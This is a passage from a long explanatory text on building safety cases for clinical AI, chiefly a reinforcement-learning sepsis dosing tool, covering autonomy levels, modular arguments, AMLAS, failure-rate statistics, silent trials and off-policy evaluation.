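The statistical test also treats every decision as independent, although each patient contributes several and a doctor who tolerates a low pressure at noon may well tolerate it again at four o'clock. If each patient contributes *m* decisions with a correlation of *r* between them, *N* decisions carry about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With ten decisions per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 29,089 decisions in scenario A would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones. The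 test also does not account for the model and the clinicians having faced the same patients, which may cause an error in the opposite direction. The counts are still useful, but a safety case should not rely on the reported significance levels.

The study supports the narrow claim that, in these records, the AI Clinician chose four kinds of extreme dose less often than doctors did. This is useful because it gives a team a measurable hazard from which to write requirements.

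### Untreated low blood pressure at three levels of autonomy

Festor and colleagues cite a general principle that more autonomous systems need stricter safety requirements. Scenario A shows what this means in practice. Suppose that in every case the patient's pressure must recover, or a clinician must have changed the treatment, within 20 minutes of falling below 55. The team then has to decide who or what performs each task along the way. The numbers in this table are only examples:

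| Task | Level 1: tool suggests doses | Level 2: tool changes doses, doctor watches | Level 3: tool changes doses, doctor on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the low pressure | A nurse responds to the bedside alarm within 2 minutes | The tool detects it within 1 minute, and the doctor can see the same reading | The tool detects it within 1 minute and checks it against a second sensor |
| Choose a treatment | The doctor chooses a dose before seeing the tool's | The tool chooses, and a fixed rule blocks the unsafe choice | The tool chooses under the same rule, with test results for every patient group in the operating scope |
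| Catch a bad choice | Doctors reject at least 90% of unsafe recommendations in tests | The doctor takes over within 2 minutes in at least 90% of drills | The tool calls for help if readings are missing, the patient leaves the operating scope or the pressure has not risen after 5 minutes |
| Correct the treatment | A nurse changes the pump on the doctor's instructions | The doctor overrides the pump | The tool keeps an agreed dose running until the doctor arrives |

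At level 1, nearly all the requirements apply to staff. The tool mostly has to avoid misleading them, for example by showing the age of the pressure reading beside each dose. At level 2, the tool takes over detection and treatment, while the doctor has to notice its mistakes. At level 3, the tool also has to detect when it is failing.

The hospital still has duties at level 3, because someone has to answer the call. At Northgate, the doctor needs three minutes to arrive and five to change the infusion, so the tool must call within 12 minutes of the pressure falling. At Fell Valley, the doctor may need 15 minutes to arrive at night, and the five minutes to change the infusion use up the rest of the 20 minutes, so no tool could meet the requirement there.

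The model's permitted error rate also depends on who or what checks its choices. Suppose the team will accept a proportion *h* of low-pressure episodes going untreated because of the tool, and checks catch a proportion *c* of the model's unsafe choices. The model may then make an unsafe choice in at most *h* / (1 − *c*) of episodes. If *h* is one in 1,000 and doctors at level 1 catch 90% of unsafe choices, the limit is one in 100 episodes. If the tool's own checks at level 3 catch only half, the limit is one in 500. To support these limits with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 independent episodes for the first and 1,500 for the second, with no unsafe choices in any of them. An error rate like the retrained AI Clinician's one in eight would be far too high at either level without a fixed rule to block the unsafe choices.

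Patients whose doctors have deliberately accepted a low pressure need their own requirements. At level 1, the doctor can decline the tool's advice. At levels 2 and 3, the doctor has to set a different target or exclude the patient before the tool starts, because otherwise the fixed rule would force a treatment the doctor has decided against.

Writing the requirements can also show that a tool is unsuitable for a higher level of autonomy. The AI Clinician was trained on records divided into four-hour blocks, so it never learned to respond to a fall in blood pressure over a few minutes. That may be tolerable at level 1, where a nurse and a doctor respond to the alarm. At level 2 or 3, this limitation would conflict with the 20-minute limit, and the developers would need a faster model or a separate controller for sudden falls.

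### If the rules are known, why use a model?

One objection to these requirements is that if doctors can write down which choices are safe, the hospital could follow those rules without using a learned model.

In their article for the University of York, Festor and Komorowski explain that doctors may not know a patient's ideal dose, but they do know that some extremes are harmful, such as giving more fluid to someone already overloaded with it. The rules exclude those extremes and leave the choice among the other doses open. The four conditions in the 2022 study occurred at no more than 16% of decision points, so at the remaining 84% or more, the rules exclude none of the model's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

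This shows that there is still a decision for a model to make, but not that the AI Clinician makes it well. The 2022 counts measure its behaviour only at the extremes, where simple rules would do better. A hospital should therefore compare the model and its rules with ordinary care and with a simpler alternative, in which doctors choose the doses and an alarm sounds when they are about to leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The alarm would need its own trial, since the kidney alert that may have increased deaths at two hospitals also used a simple rule. If the alarm prevents most of the harm, the manufacturer would have to show that the model improves the other doses enough to justify the hazards it adds.

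## Arranging the argument so that it changes with autonomy and readiness

When a tool moves from level 1 to level 3, much of the work of controlling low blood pressure shifts from doctors and nurses to the tool. The work shifts again if the tool moves to a hospital with fewer staff. If the safety argument is divided into modules, a team can replace only the claims that a change affects. This is easier than writing a new safety case for every combination of level and hospital, because much of the text would be identical.

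The top claim is always "the tool is acceptably safe for this use, at this level, at this site". The argument for it has up to four modules:

| Module | What the team has to prove | What it assumes of the other modules |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool makes unsafe choices no more often than a stated limit, in every patient group within the operating scope | The site supplies the data the model needs |
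| Human oversight | Clinicians catch at least a stated share of unsafe choices and correct them before the patient comes to harm | The tool's errors are of the kind and frequency used in the tests, and the site gives clinicians enough time |
| Site | Data, equipment, staffing and fallback meet the stated conditions, even on the worst shift | The other modules list everything they need from the site |
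| Monitoring after release | Someone will notice when any claim stops being true, and will restrict or stop the tool in time | The other modules set limits that staff can measure, and the site gives someone authority to act |

Every assumption in the last column must also appear as a claim in another module, or nobody will prove it. Suppose the model module assumes that pressure readings are less than a minute old, while the site module claims only that "monitoring is adequate". Each module looks complete, but nobody has shown that the readings are that recent.

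The modules can also end up supporting each other in a circle. A manufacturer may defend a high error rate because doctors check every dose, while the hospital defends brief checks because the tool is usually right. To avoid this, the modules should exchange measurements and not conclusions. The model module establishes *e*, the share of low-pressure episodes in which the tool makes an unsafe choice. The oversight module establishes *c*, the share of those choices that clinicians catch. The top-level argument then applies the limit from the safety requirements, with *h* again the share of untreated episodes that the team accepts:

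*e* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *h*

The two measurements can affect each other, because people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose an update cuts unsafe choices from one in 100 episodes to one in 500, but doctors come to trust the model more and catch only 50% of them instead of 90%. One in 1,000 episodes still goes untreated. A team that improves the model therefore has to test the doctors again with the new version.

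### Building the model module with AMLAS

AMLAS supplies most of the model module. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six AMLAS stages using the example of a car that has to detect stop signs. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular tool. The last column below applies the stages to the sepsis tool.

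| Stage | Main claim in the pattern | Stop-sign example | Sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames | Make an unsafe choice in at most one in 100 low-pressure episodes |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements preserve the intent of stage 1 | A detection score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare | The same limit in every patient group, including when readings are late |
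| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | UK signs only, with equal numbers of each | Enough patients who received each dose in each condition |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the development process suit the requirements | A log that justifies using a well-known detector | A log that justifies the reward and any penalties |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data the developers did not use | Obscured signs in fog and low light | Sudden collapses, and patients with heart failure |
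| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold in the real system, and someone manages any broken assumptions | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer | Repeat the tests with the hospital's monitors and records |

The first pattern splits the argument into development and deployment. The development branch starts with the stage 2 requirements and ends with the stage 5 test results, which support it directly. The data and learning patterns give reasons to trust the data and the model, but they do not show that the model meets a requirement. Good records from stages 3 and 4 therefore cannot make up for a failed test at stage 5.

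Stage 2 is easy to get wrong, because the team has to turn a statement about safety into something it can measure on a model. The car's three safety requirements cover missed signs, false detections and signs placed more than 1.2 metres from their true position, but the example combines them into a single detection score. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely define safety, and their example has this problem, because a detector could miss more signs and still get the same score by placing the others more accurately. The developers would still have to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies each requirement. A sepsis team would do better to set separate limits for withholding vasopressors and for giving too much fluid.

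At stage 3, the car's images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not appear on UK roads. A sepsis team cannot clean its data so easily, because older treatment habits affect all of the AI Clinician's records. The data are also harder to balance. The 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses make 18,750 pairings, more than the 17,083 admissions in the development records. Each admission contributes several decisions, but doctors will have tried some pairings rarely or never.

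Stage 5 requires a test team independent of the developers, and test data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Where possible, the team adds mathematical proof. For the stop-sign detector, the team could prove that fog below a certain density never changes the classification of any image in the test set. For the sepsis tool, it might prove that an error of 2 millimetres of mercury in the blood pressure reading never changes a recommendation from some vasopressor to none. For the AI Clinician, that proof could fail near the boundaries between its 750 states, where a small change in one reading can move the patient into another state.

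Stage 6 overlaps with the site and monitoring modules. Paterson and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the tool against its requirements while it runs, so that the wider system can switch to a backup. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. When a team applied AMLAS to a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, it discovered during deployment that the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Checking only the diagnoses would have counted these cases as successes. Because this hazard was new, the team had to go back to its hazard analysis.

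AMLAS fits the sepsis tool imperfectly. It focuses on supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) expected the advice on safety requirements and data to be the main benefit for reinforcement learning, which leaves less help with stages 4 and 5. Researchers who applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician found the first two stages a significant challenge, because sepsis and the setting in which doctors treat it are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatment.

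AMLAS also depends on the earlier safety analysis having found the right requirements, an assumption recorded in its first pattern. Other teams have used the method for emergency braking and wildfire alerts, which shows that people can follow it, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to safer tools.

### From the model to the whole system

Before AMLAS, several of the same York researchers proposed a pattern specifically for clinical diagnosis. *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) uses retinal disease as an example to examine the argument that published diagnostic systems leave implicit. That argument is roughly that the model matched the experts on test images, so it will diagnose patients safely. The pattern turns the missing steps into explicit claims that a team has to support. For an eye clinic,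 the team would have to show, among other things, that the test patients resemble the clinic's patients and that the experts' performance is a suitable benchmark. The second claim would be hard to support for the sepsis tool, because doctors do not agree on the best dose.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument, which York researchers published in 2025, has three layers. The top layer is an argument about ethical acceptability, the middle layer is a safety argument for the whole system, and the bottom layer uses AMLAS to cover the learned component. The four modules here correspond roughly to the lower two layers. The ethical layer adds the question of who bears the remaining risk. A sepsis tool could reduce deaths overall while increasing them among patients with heart failure, and an argument based only on total deaths would not reveal this.

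Working down from the whole system also changes what the team has to show about the model. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to consider other safeguards before setting the model's requirements. A backup that does not use machine learning may make those requirements less demanding, and a clinician may too, as long as the team allows for automation bias. In a cancer-screening system, for example, the model's requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician examines its output.

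*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines types of safety claim. It was written mainly for generative AI, but three of the types suit clinical tools. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose. A marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as something else, such as current care. An envelope-constrained claim is that it is safe within tested limits and will stop, reduce its activity or hand over to a person when it leaves them.

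Marginal claims are tempting for the sepsis tool because there is no correct dose to test against. But in the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, such claims often lacked a numerical threshold or any account of how safe the baseline was. Their case study has a similar weakness. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model. On 200 invented tenders, the human pair was inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pair 2.8%. The acceptance threshold was 5%. If that threshold applies to the difference between the pairs, the government would have accepted an inconsistency rate of 8%, more than twice that of the human pair. Consistency is also a weak measure, since two reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

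"No worse than doctors" would be just as weak a claim for the sepsis tool. In the records that Festor and colleagues studied in 2022, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated 54% of the time, sometimes for good reason. A tool that left it untreated half the time would pass the comparison even if those patients needed treatment, so the claim also needs an absolute limit.

### Which module carries the weight at each level

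Levels 1 to 3 use all four modules, while level 4 has no human oversight. As the level rises, the main support for the top claim moves from the clinician to the tool:

| Level | Model | Human oversight | Site | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tool suggests | Rarely gives unsafe advice and shows how old its data are | **Main support:** doctors judge for themselves and reject unsafe advice | Doctors have time for every check | Staff track how often doctors reject advice |
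| 2: tool acts under constant watch | Changes treatment slowly enough for a person to follow | **Main support:** the clinician notices trouble and interrupts in time | One clinician can watch without other duties, and the override works | Staff review every override and late response |
| 3: tool acts, clinician on call | **Main support:** recognises when it may be wrong and calls for help | **Main support:** a clinician answers and corrects the treatment in time | Calls get through, and someone is free to answer | An independent alarm catches cases where the tool should have called |
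| 4: tool acts alone | **Main support:** treats every patient in its operating scope safely | No claim | Staff keep other patients off the tool | Staff can detect harm without relying on the tool |

The safety argument relies most on human oversight at both level 1 and level 2, but evidence that oversight works at one level does not show that it works at the other. At level 1, the doctor has to judge a dose before it is given, whereas at level 2 the doctor has to stay alert through hours in which nothing goes wrong, then act within minutes. A doctor who is good at the first task may be poor at the second.

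At level 3, the effects of the two main supports multiply. If the tool recognises a share *d* of its unsafe choices and clinicians answer a share *r* of the resulting calls in time, the share caught is *c* = *d* × *r*. Suppose the team accepts one untreated episode in 1,000, and the tool recognises 95% of its unsafe choices. If clinicians answer every call in time, the tool may make an unsafe choice in one episode in 50. If they are too busy to answer more than 80% in time, the limit falls to about one in 240, even though the tool's self-checks are just as good.

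An envelope-constrained claim suits level 3 because it includes the handover. At level 4 there is nobody to take over, so *c* is zero and the tool itself must meet the limit of one in 1,000. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 independent episodes without an unsafe choice, ten times as many as in the level 1 example. The tool would also need a safe way to stop by itself, which a tool that controls noradrenaline does not have. This supports Festor and colleagues' doubts about level 4 for drug dosing.

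### The same level at a less prepared site

If the tool moves from Northgate to Fell Valley and stays at level 1, the missing conditions appear first in the site module, but supplying them can change the other three modules.

Fell Valley needs arterial lines to bring its daytime delay within 20 minutes. If it uses the tool only for patients who already have a line, the operating scope narrows. Doctors tend to place these lines in sicker patients, so the manufacturer's average results may not apply, and the model module needs results for this group. If the hospital instead gives a line to every patient treated with the tool, the scope can stay the same, but it must count the risks of the extra lines, such as bleeding and infection.

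The oversight module changes too. Fell Valley's doctor covers six patients during the day, one more than Northgate's doctor, so tests at Northgate do not show how many unsafe recommendations this doctor would reject. The monitoring module has to rely on results pooled with similar hospitals. The argument still fails at night, so the tool must stay off then.

Local conditions can affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues note that predictions of death among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. If Fell Valley fills its six beds and starts admitting only the sickest patients, the model will be making predictions for a different population, although nobody has changed the software.

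A manufacturer might argue that a tool is safe at a new hospital because a similar one has worked well elsewhere. Lee and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool with the same design and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. They accept this reasoning for an early safety case, but warn that it weakens as the systems or settings diverge. It can give some support to the model module, but it provides no evidence of how many doctors are on duty at Fell Valley.

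### The sepsis tool's argument at level 1 and level 3

Because Northgate is the better-prepared hospital, the two versions below use it to show what autonomy alone changes. In both, the team accepts that the tool may cause one in 1,000 low-pressure episodes to go untreated, and requires treatment to be corrected within 20 minutes. All figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Level 1 | Level 3 | Change |
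|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is acceptably safe for Northgate's adult sepsis patients, except those from surgery, when a doctor decides every dose | The tool is acceptably safe for the same patients when it changes doses itself and a doctor is on call | **Changed** |
| Model 1 | The test records resemble Northgate's patients | They also show how pressure responds to treatment from minute to minute | **Changed** |
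| Model 2 | The tool gives unsafe advice in at most one in 100 low-pressure episodes | The tool makes an unsafe choice in at most one in 500 | **Changed** |
| Model 3 | None | The tool recognises at least half of its unsafe choices and calls a doctor within 12 minutes of the pressure falling | **New** |
| Oversight 1 | Doctors choose a dose before they see the tool's | None | **Dropped** |
| Oversight 2 | Doctors reject at least 90% of unsafe advice | A doctor answers every call and corrects the treatment within 8 minutes | **Changed** |
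| Oversight 3 | Doctors can choose doses safely without the tool | Same | **New evidence needed** |
| Site 1 | Pressure readings reach the tool within a minute | Readings from two independent sensors do so | **Changed** |
| Site 2 | One doctor covers no more than five patients | A doctor is always free to answer, even if two calls come together | **Changed** |
| Site 3 | Staff keep patients from surgery off the tool | Same | Unchanged |
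| Site 4 | If the tool stops, staff follow the written dosing protocol | The pump also holds an agreed dose until a doctor arrives | **Changed** |
| Monitoring 1 | A weekly review compares rejected advice with the expected rate | A separate alarm reports untreated low pressure at once, and the weekly review covers every call and missed call | **Changed** |
| Monitoring 2 | A named safety officer can withdraw the tool | Same | Unchanged |
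| Monitoring 3 | The hospital and manufacturer warn each other before making changes | Same | Unchanged |

Only three of the 14 rows stay the same, although the hospital, patients and drugs have not changed. A hospital that treats level 3 as a software setting and keeps its level 1 safety case would be relying on mostly irrelevant claims.

The third oversight claim is worded the same at levels 1 and 3 but needs different evidence. At level 1, doctors choose doses every day, so their ordinary work shows that they can manage without the tool. At level 3, they may go weeks without choosing one, so the hospital has to test whether they still can.

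The eight-minute response time also needs to be measured again, because Northgate's figure comes from a doctor who has been following the patient. A doctor who has left dosing to the tool since the morning may need several more minutes to work out what has happened. The limit of one in 500 assumes that doctors answer every call in time. If they miss one call in ten, the limit becomes one in 550.

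Northgate could not defend the level 3 version with the current AI Clinician. The model learned from four-hour blocks, so it cannot meet the first model claim, and it has no proven way to detect its own unsafe choices. Even at level 1, the manufacturer would have to show that the model and a fixed rule against unsafe choices together meet the limit of one in 100.

### The weakest module sets the highest level

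The top claim holds only if every module's claims hold. For each module, the team can find the highest level at which its claims hold. The permitted level can then be no higher than the lowest of these four results:

permitted level ≤ min(model, oversight, site, monitoring)

At any higher level, at least one module would fail, so the top claim would fail too. Suppose a manufacturer supplies Northgate with a faster model that supports level 3, and drills show that doctors answer its calls in time, but the hospital still relies on a weekly review and has no independent alarm. Its monitoring would still limit the system to level 2.

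The hospital can operate no higher than the lowest result, and it still has to check every module at that level. Northgate has no clinician who can watch each patient's dosing continuously, so it fails at level 2 even though it could answer calls at level 3. It has to stay at level 1 until it improves its monitoring or hires someone to watch.

An eye clinic with nobody who can check the images cannot provide the human oversight that levels 1 to 3 require. A safety case at level 4 does not rely on oversight, so the clinic can use a tool only if its model is safe enough to work alone.

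Many engineers would object that strength in one module can offset weakness in another. They have good grounds, because redundancy works this way and AMLAS allows it. Under the formula *e* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *h*, a more accurate model can make up for doctors who catch fewer errors.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two forms of argument. In a barrier argument, several independent safeguards protect against the same harm, so one can work if another fails. In a layered argument, every layer has to meet its own criteria. A sepsis tool needs both forms. The model and the doctor are two barriers against a bad dose, so the team may set a looser limit for one if it sets a stricter limit for the other. Once the limits are set, each has to meet its own, because the calculation depends on both figures.

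An offset is legitimate if the team rewrites the claims and proves the new ones. At Fell Valley, a patient with an arterial line could still wait 23 minutes at night, 15 of them for the doctor to arrive. If the hospital trained nurses to raise noradrenaline under a written protocol, the delay would fall to eight minutes. Drills could confirm that the nurses had offset the doctor's absence. The hospital would still have to show that the doctor has time to check the tool's recommendations.

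Other safeguards cannot make up for every weakness. A doctor cannot correct small dosing errors when nobody knows the right dose, and two barriers that share a sensor may fail together. Monitoring can protect later patients, but a weekly review comes too late for a patient whose blood pressure is falling now. A team can count only safeguards whose effect it has measured, so a general belief that "our doctors are excellent" does not justify a weaker model.

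Because of the ceiling, patients may miss the benefit of a good model while a hospital fixes its rotas or alarms. But the ceiling also helps the hospital decide where to spend its money. At Northgate, an independent alarm would do more to raise the permitted level than another improvement to the model.

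## Collecting evidence about the model

The model module has to show how often the tool makes an unsafe choice. Developers more often report average performance, which can be excellent even when the tool misses many of the patients it should protect.

As part of a chest X-ray project in Greater Manchester, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, tested software that moves an X-ray up the reporting queue when it detects possible signs of lung cancer. They estimated that 99.95% of the X-rays left in the normal queue showed no cancer. But they had assumed that only 1% of patients had a visible cancer, so software that flagged nothing would have scored 99%. To measure the hazard itself, missed cancers, they ran the software on X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed disease. It missed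 53, about one in 24. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers included only cancers where a radiologist had reported something abnormal, and they used the same X-rays to help choose the software's settings.

NHS Digital warns that high performance is not the same as safe performance. A model may do well on typical cases of a disease and badly on its rare forms, and if the test data contain few rare cases, the errors on them will barely lower the overall score. The sepsis team should therefore report results for each hazard separately and break them down by patient group, such as patients with heart failure.

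The tests become more demanding as autonomy rises:

| What the team tests | Level 1: tool suggests | Level 2: tool acts under constant watch | Level 3: tool acts, clinician on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choices | Each recommendation by itself | Sequences of doses, because each dose changes the patient's condition | Sequences as long as the tool may run unwatched |
| Patient groups and rare conditions | Doctors get a warning about groups with weak or few results | Staff keep those groups off the tool | The tool also detects such patients if they reach it by mistake |
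| Missing or unusual data | The tool shows doctors what is missing | The tool stops changing doses and alerts the person watching | The tool calls early enough for a doctor to arrive |
| Recognising its own errors | Helpful | Helpful | Essential, with a measured success rate |

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a tool fails at a true rate of *p*, and testers try it on *n* independent cases. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

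(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. It works for more than about 30 cases. If testers do see failures, they need more cases to support the same claim:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
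|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The testers have to fix the number of cases in advance. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

One hospital may need years to collect this many cases. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The model covered 1,052 admissions in six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. At that rate, the hospital would need 17 months to reach 3,000 cases and 14 years to reach 30,000, by which time treatment would have changed.

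The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, that they represent the patients the tool will be used for, and that testers can recognise a failure. Clinical data often violate all three assumptions.

Repeated records from one patient are not independent. Engineers who test cars have the same problem with video frames. *NUP-REPORT 1.0*, a proposed standard for testing pedestrian detection, advises counting separate events instead of the thousands of frames that a few events produce. A hospital should likewise count patients, or at least well-separated episodes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

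Failures cluster when a system stays for a while in conditions it cannot handle. If the sepsis tool gives a wrong result at noon because of a patient's unusual physiology, it will probably still be wrong at one o'clock. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a test with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few. One likely reason is that a test with no failures may never have reached the difficult conditions, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that failures do not cluster. They also found that testing is futile unless the assessor already has good grounds for confidence in the system. Records of how developers chose the data and built the model can supply some of those grounds.

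A large test set can also contain too few patients from a particular group. If 5% of 3,000 test patients have heart failure, that group has 150 patients, and seeing no failures among them supports only the claim that their failure rate is below one in 50. Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 would take 60,000 ordinary admissions, so testers should look for extra heart-failure patients at other hospitals. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

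The last condition is that the reference answers are correct. If they reveal only half of the tool's failures, a test with no observed failures supports an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. Sepsis dosing has no agreed correct answer. Testers can count extreme doses that are clearly unsafe, but finding none doesn't show how often doses are slightly wrong.

### Silent trials

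In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. This exposes problems with live data before they can affect treatment.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model from Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 90% on images held back from the original data. In the first silent trial, its AUC fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it classified every kidney as blocked.

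The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of their blockages were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC by only one percentage point. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 85%. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it reached about 91% in a second silent trial.

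The results by patient group are much weaker than they look. In the second trial, the model detected every blocked kidney in girls, with a reported confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the test included only six observations of blocked kidneys in girls. Even if all six were independent, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, so the model could be missing more than a third of such cases. The six may not be independent, since the 75 observations of blocked kidneys in the whole trial came from 28 patients.

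*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, recommends freezing the model before a silent trial and then recording delays, missing data, results by group, and how often patients fall outside the population the model supports. At Northgate, such a trial could have revealed that the tool receives no record of fluid given during surgery. Another hospital's records may have different gaps, so each site needs some local testing. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

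The Manchester team used the results of its silent trial to choose settings and prepare the hospital's safety case. A silent trial works well for that software because showing its output to doctors would not change what is on the X-ray. It is seriously limited for a dosing tool because the patient receives the doctor's dose, so the tool's next recommendation is for a patient the doctor has been treating. The trial can show how many single recommendations are unsafe, which suits level 1, but not what happens after the tool has chosen six doses in a row.

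### Explanations as evidence

A team can also try to find out why a model makes its predictions. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, did this for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of pneumonia and other complications.

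The researchers chose a neural network because its AUC was 92%, compared with 83% for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can interpret more directly. They then used three kinds of explanation as evidence in a partial safety argument:

- **Influential training cases.** The researchers trained one model with and one without patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours. They picked a test patient on whom the two models disagreed and calculated which training cases had pushed the prediction the wrong way. Three of the 15 most harmful were patients whose tube removal had failed, so the researchers left such patients out of the training data.
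- **Important inputs.** The model relied most on sedation, the oxygen setting, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures, which matches clinical expectations. Ethnicity, gender and age had little influence.
- **Smallest changes that reverse a prediction.** For one patient, at least five inputs had to change before the model switched from "continue ventilation" to "ready". This suggests that a small error in one reading would not have changed that prediction.

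Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety alone. They note that the last result covers a single patient and leave that part of the argument unfinished. The evidence about training cases also centres on one test patient, so it can suggest a problem in the data but not show how common it is.

The list of important inputs is only limited evidence that the model judges whether a patient is ready to have the tube removed. Clinicians set the ventilator mode, and they may change it when they are preparing to remove the tube. The model could therefore have learned to predict what clinicians are about to do, and the list would look just as sensible. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem in healthcare reinforcement learning, where some inputs are consequences of the action being evaluated.

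Showing that the model works equally well for women and men, and for old and young patients, requires separate results for each group, even if gender and age have little influence on its output. Leaving failed removals out of the training data may be sensible, but the test data must include them because those patients suffered the harm that the safety case is about.

### Why dosing is harder to test than diagnosis

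The weaning model learned from labelled examples, so testers can compare its predictions with the labels. Festor and colleagues explain that testing is harder with reinforcement learning because the model is supposed to improve on doctors' decisions rather than copy them.

| Question for the testers | Supervised learning: eye screening | Reinforcement learning: sepsis doses |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right answer? | A specialist's diagnosis | Doctors do not agree on one |
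| Can they see whether the tool was right when it disagreed with a doctor? | Yes, by asking another specialist to examine the eye | No, because the patient received only the doctor's dose |
| How soon can they see a mistake? | As soon as the specialist answers | Between minutes and weeks later |
| Can the model learn by trial and error? | It does not need to | Not safely, and no simulator is realistic enough |

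Past outcomes can also mislead, because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively. Suppose 50 of 100 very ill patients die after a high dose of noradrenaline, while 10 of 100 less ill patients die after a low dose. The high dose will look five times as deadly even if it saved lives. Developers can adjust for each patient's recorded severity of illness, but not for signs that a doctor saw and never wrote down.

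High reward is not evidence of safety until the team has shown that the reward matches what patients need. Rewarding survival after 90 days gives the model little information about which of many doses helped. The model learns more quickly if developers reward a rise in blood pressure instead, but it may then recommend doses that do harm later.

### Estimating results from old decisions

Since developers cannot safely try out a new policy, they usually estimate its results from records of patients whom doctors treated without it, which is called off-policy evaluation. *Beyond Prediction* lists the main methods and finds that studies use them inconsistently.

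Direct methods predict what would happen under the new policy with a model fitted to the records, so an error in that model can spoil the estimate. Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the new policy would have chosen. For a patient with *T* decisions, the weight is:

*w* = (*p*₁/*q*₁) × (*p*₂/*q*₂) × … × (*p*_T/*q*_T)

Here *p* is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose at each decision, and *q* is the probability that doctors would. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches.

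The number of patients that importance sampling can use falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If the new policy chooses a single dose at each decision and doctors choose that dose half the time, only one patient in 1,024 will match the policy over ten decisions. Of the 17,083 admissions used to develop the AI Clinician, about 17 would match.

*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* compared its model's dosing of dexmedetomidine, a sedative, with doctors' dosing on 2,531 admissions. A direct method scored the model at 0.39 and the doctors at −0.05, but importance sampling scored the model at −0.48 and the doctors at 0.28. The importance weights were so uneven that the 2,531 admissions provided about as much information as 3.33 patients. On a second set of 274 admissions, both methods favoured the model, but the effective sample size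 was still only eight.

*EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, argues that agreement between importance sampling and a simulation is stronger evidence than either alone. Agreement is stronger evidence against errors that affect only one of the methods, but if both rely on records that leave out the same bedside signs, they can agree and both be wrong.

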